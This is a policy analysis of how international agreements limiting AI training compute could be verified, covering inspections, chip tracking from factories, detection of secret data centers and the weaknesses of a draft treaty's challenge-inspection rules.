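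In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report led by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe a check that relies on cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string computed from data. It does not reveal the data, but it would expose an operator who later presented different data. Equipment at the operator's site would produce commitments as the chips worked. The operator would later send the encrypted data to a neutral data center that both sides had built and guarded. The center would check the data against the commitments and run the other side's secret tests, and each side would learn only the results.

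The commitments could come from "confidential computing", a feature of some leading AI chips that protects data while the chip processes it, or from new hardware in the network. Harack and colleagues think the network hardware might take as little as several months of focused work to design and deploy. They judge that nobody can verify rules on data center computing today, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible.

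Inspectors would learn much less under this scheme, but they would still have to go inside. Both sides must inspect all the hardware and then monitor it continuously, because a single unrecorded cable could carry data past the checks. The two optimistic 2025 reports are not fully independent, since Miles Brundage worked on both.

### Spying and sabotage

A foreign inspector might steal a model's weights, copy the code that produced it or see customers' private data. Scher and colleagues propose logging inspectors' access to training data and forbidding them to remove data or storage devices. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors live on site and have limited contact with their home country.

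Nuclear inspections offer several precedents for protecting secrets. Under START I, escorts accompanied the inspectors, and the host could examine their equipment when they arrived. The host could cover a missile's warheads so that inspectors could count the warheads without seeing their design. The IAEA operates more than 1,400 cameras, and a camera can store its pictures on site for inspectors to collect, which avoids a live feed that a spy could watch.

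These precautions would work well for counting chips, because an operator could cover screens and labels while still letting inspectors read the identifiers they needed. They would not protect code that inspectors have to read, because inspectors could remember ideas from it even if they were searched on leaving. Cameras without live feeds have a different weakness, which is that the host can withhold the footage, as Iran did with IAEA recordings from 2021.

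Devices that inspectors leave behind may worry operators more than the inspectors do. A network tap that sends data to a verifier could also send it to a spy agency, and a remote off switch would be a tempting target for hackers. Harack and colleagues suggest simple, single-purpose devices that the two sides could build together with older manufacturing methods, and are warier of new features inside advanced chips because checking a finished chip completely would destroy it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve the use of tools that can also shut chips down.

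The operator also has reason to fear that the verifier's equipment could hide secrets in ordinary messages. *If you can't trust then verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a system in which that equipment sends out only a signature and a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for each output of a model. The operator can recompute the hash to confirm that the message contains nothing else. The verifier then chooses thousands of outputs a day to audit. The system addresses smuggling by the equipment, but not by a person who has seen the code.

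### Military sites and sovereignty

Armed forces and intelligence agencies also use AI chips, and the location of a military data center may be secret. Article VII of MIRI's draft allows less physical access and more automated checks at sensitive sites. Harack and colleagues propose research on data centers in shipping containers, which inspectors could check and equip with monitors before the owner moved them to an undisclosed location.

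The United States and the Soviet Union revealed the locations of their missile bases, but other states have refused to take comparable risks. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would expose the system that protected his regime, according to Harack and colleagues. Special treatment for military sites would ease such fears, but a cheating state would also know where to put its forbidden work. Scher and colleagues add that other members may think it unfair to have different rules for different sites.

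Governments might also object to foreign officials controlling what happens inside private companies on their territory. Scher and colleagues note that the United States already keeps government inspectors in nuclear plants and slaughterhouses, and that Congress passed a law in 1998 to make American firms comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. But those resident inspectors work for the US government, and the foreign monitors who lived beside missile plants under the INF Treaty could not go inside.

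None of these inspectors had the powers that Article IV would give to Americans and Chinese. IAEA inspectors check a state's accounts, but they do not decide which reactor experiments a company may run. Any other state that accepted the draft would also give up more than the two leading members would, because each of those two could veto the technical body's decisions. Koopmanschap and Barten found that seven of the eight proposals they compared include on-site inspectors, but they deliberately left sovereignty out of their analysis.

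### Political acceptance in late 2026

Support for verification has grown inside the AI industry. In the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They asked for research and diplomacy, which is a much smaller commitment than letting Chinese officials read their employers' code.

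In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its own employees' access. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. This arrangement goes beyond self-reporting, which cannot replace external oversight, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

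Anthropic invited METR's staff and set the terms of their access. Unlike foreign inspectors, they do not report to a rival government or check whether the United States is keeping a promise. The arrangement may provide useful experience with access rules and redactions, but it provides little evidence about whether Anthropic or the US government would admit an inspector sent by the Chinese government.

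Governments have moved more slowly. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents, but Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). By November they were working on a formal dialogue and an emergency channel (Brookings, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*). Trump and Xi also agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). An emergency channel or a statement of principle does not require access to data centers.

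Researchers in both countries are more open to verification, particularly where it protects secrets. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues that cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Shih and colleagues also include proof-based methods as one of their three approaches, with oversight and infrastructure. Both governments would probably accept these methods more easily than resident inspectors with access to code, but the methods are among the least ready.

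## Hidden chips, secret sites and other ways to cheat

Iraq ran its secret weapons program beside buildings that inspectors visited, and a state could hide AI chips the same way. It could also leave chips out of the registry, remove them after declaring them, build a secret data center or spread a training run over many small sites. Inspectors at declared facilities would catch only some of this, so an agreement also needs evidence from factories, sales records, satellites and people.

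### Chips that never enter the registry

Millions of AI chips already exist, and as of 2024 Scher and Thiergart knew of no central effort to track them. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

One objection to searching for old chips is that new ones will soon outnumber them. According to the 2025 draft agreement, however, the absolute number of missing chips matters, not their share of the total. Epoch AI estimated that there were more than 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2026. If states registered 99% of these and one state held the remaining 150,000, it could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about eight days. A state with 15,000 would need about eleven weeks.

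The search would begin with sales records. Chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei, along with server makers, would give the authorities several years of records to compare with the registry. Foreign inspectors would check samples. Governments could also buy chips from their owners, including broken ones that someone might otherwise repair, or offer cheap electricity to owners who move their chips to a monitored site. Police could pose as buyers to expose smugglers, but only in their own countries, since few governments would tolerate foreign sting operations.

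These methods should work well against companies, which keep accounts and have reason to fear the law. They are weaker when the government is hiding the chips, because it runs the police and can falsify the records. Scher and colleagues point out that even classified programs have probably bought chips through traceable channels. This traceability helps most when the seller is in another country, and much less when a Chinese agency buys Chinese chips or an American agency buys from an American company.

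### Tracking chips from the factory

Random checks and guarded exits can reveal that chips have left a declared site. The draft also tries to prevent diversion before chips get there. Under Article VI, monitors would follow each new chip from the production of its processor and memory to its declared data center. A factory that did not allow this monitoring would have to stop making AI chips. The Executive Council, the agreement's governing body, could also cap annual production to keep states from stockpiling chips and then withdrawing.

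Scher and Thiergart argue that this kind of tracking is more reliable than looking for suspicious buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips, whereas the world has tens of thousands of data centers, most of which have no AI chips. More than 80% of the electricity that data centers used in 2024 went to computing other than AI. Inspecting every large data center would waste much of the inspectors' time and take them into government facilities that have nothing to do with AI. It could also miss secret AI sites. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips. They would still monitor data center construction, but only as a supplement.

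Monitoring would be effective at several points in the supply chain. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines used to print those processors, and two or three companies make most of the memory. Taiwan's political status complicates monitoring, but the IAEA already inspects nuclear facilities there under an agreement that includes the United States, even though Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

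Factory monitoring doesn't cover chips that left the factory before monitoring began. It could also fail if a state built its own secret production line. Scher and Thiergart expect that controls on chipmaking machines could prevent this for years, but warn that very capable AI might help a state find another way to make chips.

### Finding secret data centers

A state that has obtained undeclared chips still needs a site where it can run them. Scher and colleagues estimate how hard it would be for foreign governments to find such sites, and which methods would help.

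| H100-equivalents at the site | How hard to find | Satellites | Power monitoring | Sales records and whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | Uncertain | Somewhat useful | Not useful | Very useful |
| Under 100 | Difficult | Not useful | Not useful | Very useful |

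These are the researchers' judgments, based on the assumption that intelligence agencies take part. Under the draft, states have 120 days to register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, but according to its appendix, the search for clusters of 16 to 100 will probably take two years.

Public satellite studies support the top row better than the second. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two sites with what was publicly known about them. At Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, the developer announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seems not to have been close to complete until August. At xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, analysts could identify substations, gas turbines and cooling equipment.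 Estimates based on the cooling equipment put the site's power at 200 to 500 megawatts (MW), while the published figure was 300 MW.

Satellite images cannot show chips, and they reveal little about how a finished building is being used. The study finds them poorly suited to discovering unknown data centers. It also concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. 10,000 H100s need only about 12 MW by Scher and Thiergart's figures, so the study provides no direct evidence that satellites would reveal a site of that size.

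Epoch AI's researchers have trouble finding every data center even in the United States, where no treaty gives operators a reason to hide them. They use satellite imagery, permits and other records to build a public database, Epoch AI's *Data Centers*. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, they say that some sites are too obscure to appear in any news report or database, and that sites under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of AI computing. Intelligence agencies have better satellites and other sources, but a hostile state would also try harder to conceal its sites.

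Power use is becoming a weaker clue to secret sites as chips become more efficient. Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has about 199,000 H100-equivalents and uses 237 MW for computing, according to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026. Epoch AI projects that it will have 904,000 H100-equivalents using 395 MW by late 2028. At those rates, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 12 MW now and 4.4 MW in late 2028.

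Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest adding heat images, customs data and records of large payments. To show how much insiders can reveal, they cite three whistleblowers who in 2016 exposed the bank Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds, which led to a $415 million settlement and $83 million in rewards. The draft offers whistleblowers asylum and protection from retaliation, but not payment, which governments might see as bribing their citizens to betray them.

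Staff are the most promising source of information about small sites, because they know what is inside a building that can look ordinary from above. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* rates the effectiveness of whistleblower programs as unclear, because it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

### Training spread over many sites

A state could also avoid building a large site by using distributed training, in which several data centers work on one model and exchange updates over long-distance connections. Google trained its first Gemini models across multiple data centers, though over very fast links. Researchers have since reduced how much data the sites must exchange.

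Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that needs 100,000 H100s and splits them across 20 sites of 5,000 each. They suppose that the split might raise the cost by 30%, which a government set on cheating could easily afford. Each site would use about 6 MW, as much power as 5,500 American homes. An inspectorate that looked only for sites with 100,000 chips would miss all 20.

The draft's registration rules cover separate chips that work on the same task, and the draft bans research into training methods that would help developers avoid monitored facilities. The threshold of 16 H100-equivalents makes cheating take much more work. A group of 16 H100s would need two years to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, and about 200 such groups would need a year to reach 10^26, even if slow connections caused no losses.

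Sixteen chips are more useful for modifying an existing model. The draft limits further training of models that predate the agreement to 10^23 FLOP, because developers have already released many of them for anyone to download. Sixteen H100s could reach that limit in 73 days, by the draft's figures, without having to appear in the registry. Scher and colleagues say the threshold may have to fall to eight chips, which would make small clusters slower but give inspectors many more of them to find.

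### Challenge inspections

Satellite images, sales records and informants can all point to a suspicious building, but inspectors may still have to go inside to find out what it is. For example, they might follow a power line to an aluminum smelter that uses as much electricity as a data center. Scher and colleagues think a visit would immediately show whether the building is a data center, because rows of servers and their cooling equipment are unmistakable.

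Article X of the draft lets any member request a challenge inspection if there is credible information about dangerous AI activities. Once the Executive Council approves, the inspected state must open the site within 24 hours. During that time, officials from another member may watch the site and search the people and vehicles leaving it. These checks are important because chips, unlike uranium, leave no residue for inspectors to find later. Both the requesting state and the inspected state must accept the inspectors.

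No state would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the Council changed the limit. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, so inspectors could not visit every candidate in a large country and would need good intelligence to choose among them.

Scher and colleagues modeled this system on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives each member the right to request an inspection of any location in another member's territory. Under the Convention, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its Executive Council vote to stop it, but the draft requires every member of the Council to agree first.

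The Council's initial members are the United States and China. Article III requires consensus for all the Council's proactive decisions, and Article X repeats this rule for challenge inspections. The draft doesn't require a member to abstain when the suspected site is its own, so either country could block a visit to itself or to an ally.

This is a serious flaw in an agreement meant mainly to reassure those two countries about each other. Refusing an inspection would look suspicious, and each country would still have its own intelligence and all the data that the agreement's technical body collects. But if one country remained convinced that the other was cheating, Article XII would permit sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military action. A government could therefore bomb a suspected data center in the other country even if it had no right to inspect it first.

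### Inspections without an accuser

Andersson Sundén and colleagues proposed in June 2026 that some inspections should start automatically. A global network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, and certain anomalies would trigger an inspection without any state having to make an accusation. They argue that states have historically not requested challenge inspections when the violator had a powerful patron. A small country that suspected an ally of the United States or China of cheating would have good reason to keep quiet, even if it had the legal right to request an inspection.

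Automatic triggers would remove both this pressure and the Council's veto. But someone would have to define an anomaly in advance, and the United States and China would presumably insist on a say. A sensitive trigger would send inspectors to many innocent factories, while a less sensitive one would miss small sites. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave this calibration to later work. The triggers would also depend on data that a cheating government might control, such as its own grid records, and the government could still refuse to let inspectors in.

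Even so, the proposal improves on the draft. If the two governments agreed on the triggers before either was under suspicion, refusing a visit would mean openly breaking a rule instead of casting a legal vote. The triggers would be most useful for sites large enough to stand out in power or trade data.

### MIRI's reply: a secret project would be hard to hide

Critics object that a state could sign the agreement and start a secret project anyway. MIRI's team accepts that some chips would escape, and one member guesses the number at between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents. The team replies that a cheating state would have to defeat many different methods at once and would risk severe punishment if it failed.

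The number of people involved should also make secret projects easier to detect. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. Foreign governments could interview some of these people and notice if many of them disappeared into an unexplained project. Detection would become harder if AI systems took over more of the research, because a secret project would then need fewer people who might talk.

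MIRI's team also expects that leaders who feared human extinction would accept intrusive checks and pay for better ones. This is plausible because governments have made great efforts against threats they took seriously. But the argument depends on a level of concern that neither Washington nor Beijing has shown. A government that privately thought the danger was exaggerated would have a strong motive to cheat, and might also be the least willing to approve a challenge inspection.

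The guess about escaped chips is less reassuring than it may sound. At the speed the draft assumes, a state with only 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 117 days. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took only about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the same chips could repeat its training in about three and a half days. Developers often don't publish how much computing they use for training, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much a dangerous model would need.

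The comparison with DeepSeek-V3 also weakens the case for a looser agreement. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would be much easier to verify than MIRI's 10^24, but it would allow training runs more than 30 times as large as DeepSeek-V3's.

### Better algorithms make smaller sites dangerous

A cheating state also needs fewer chips over time. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability threefold each year. A later estimate, by Ho and colleagues in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), is about sixfold. The table applies both rates to a model that initially takes 10^26 FLOP to train, and shows how many H100s could train an equally capable one in 117 days.

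| Years of further progress | H100s needed, at threefold a year | H100s needed, at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3,300 | 1,700 |
| 2 | 1,100 | 280 |
| 3 | 370 | 46 |

By the draft's estimates, a site that intelligence agencies would probably find today could shrink enough within about two years that detection would be uncertain. Within three years at the faster rate, it would be difficult to find. MIRI's team notes that hidden chips will wear out, but two-thirds of them would have to fail every year just to offset threefold annual progress.

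When AI companies are racing each other, those with more chips also benefit from better algorithms, so they can stay ahead of a small secret project. An agreement that froze training at declared sites would remove this protection, because the secret project would only have to surpass models that were no longer improving.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that any verification system short of a draconian one could work for only a few years under such trends, because ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They would therefore ban research that makes training more efficient. They would also let the head of the technical body tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, though after 30 days the change would need the Council's approval, which either the United States or China could withhold.

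The two rates in the table come from a period of open research and heavy investment, so a ban would probably slow progress considerably. But it would also have to stop sudden advances. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut computing needs about sevenfold. They expect intelligence agencies to notice a large research project, but concede that work on an entirely new approach might need only a few researchers and commonly available computers.
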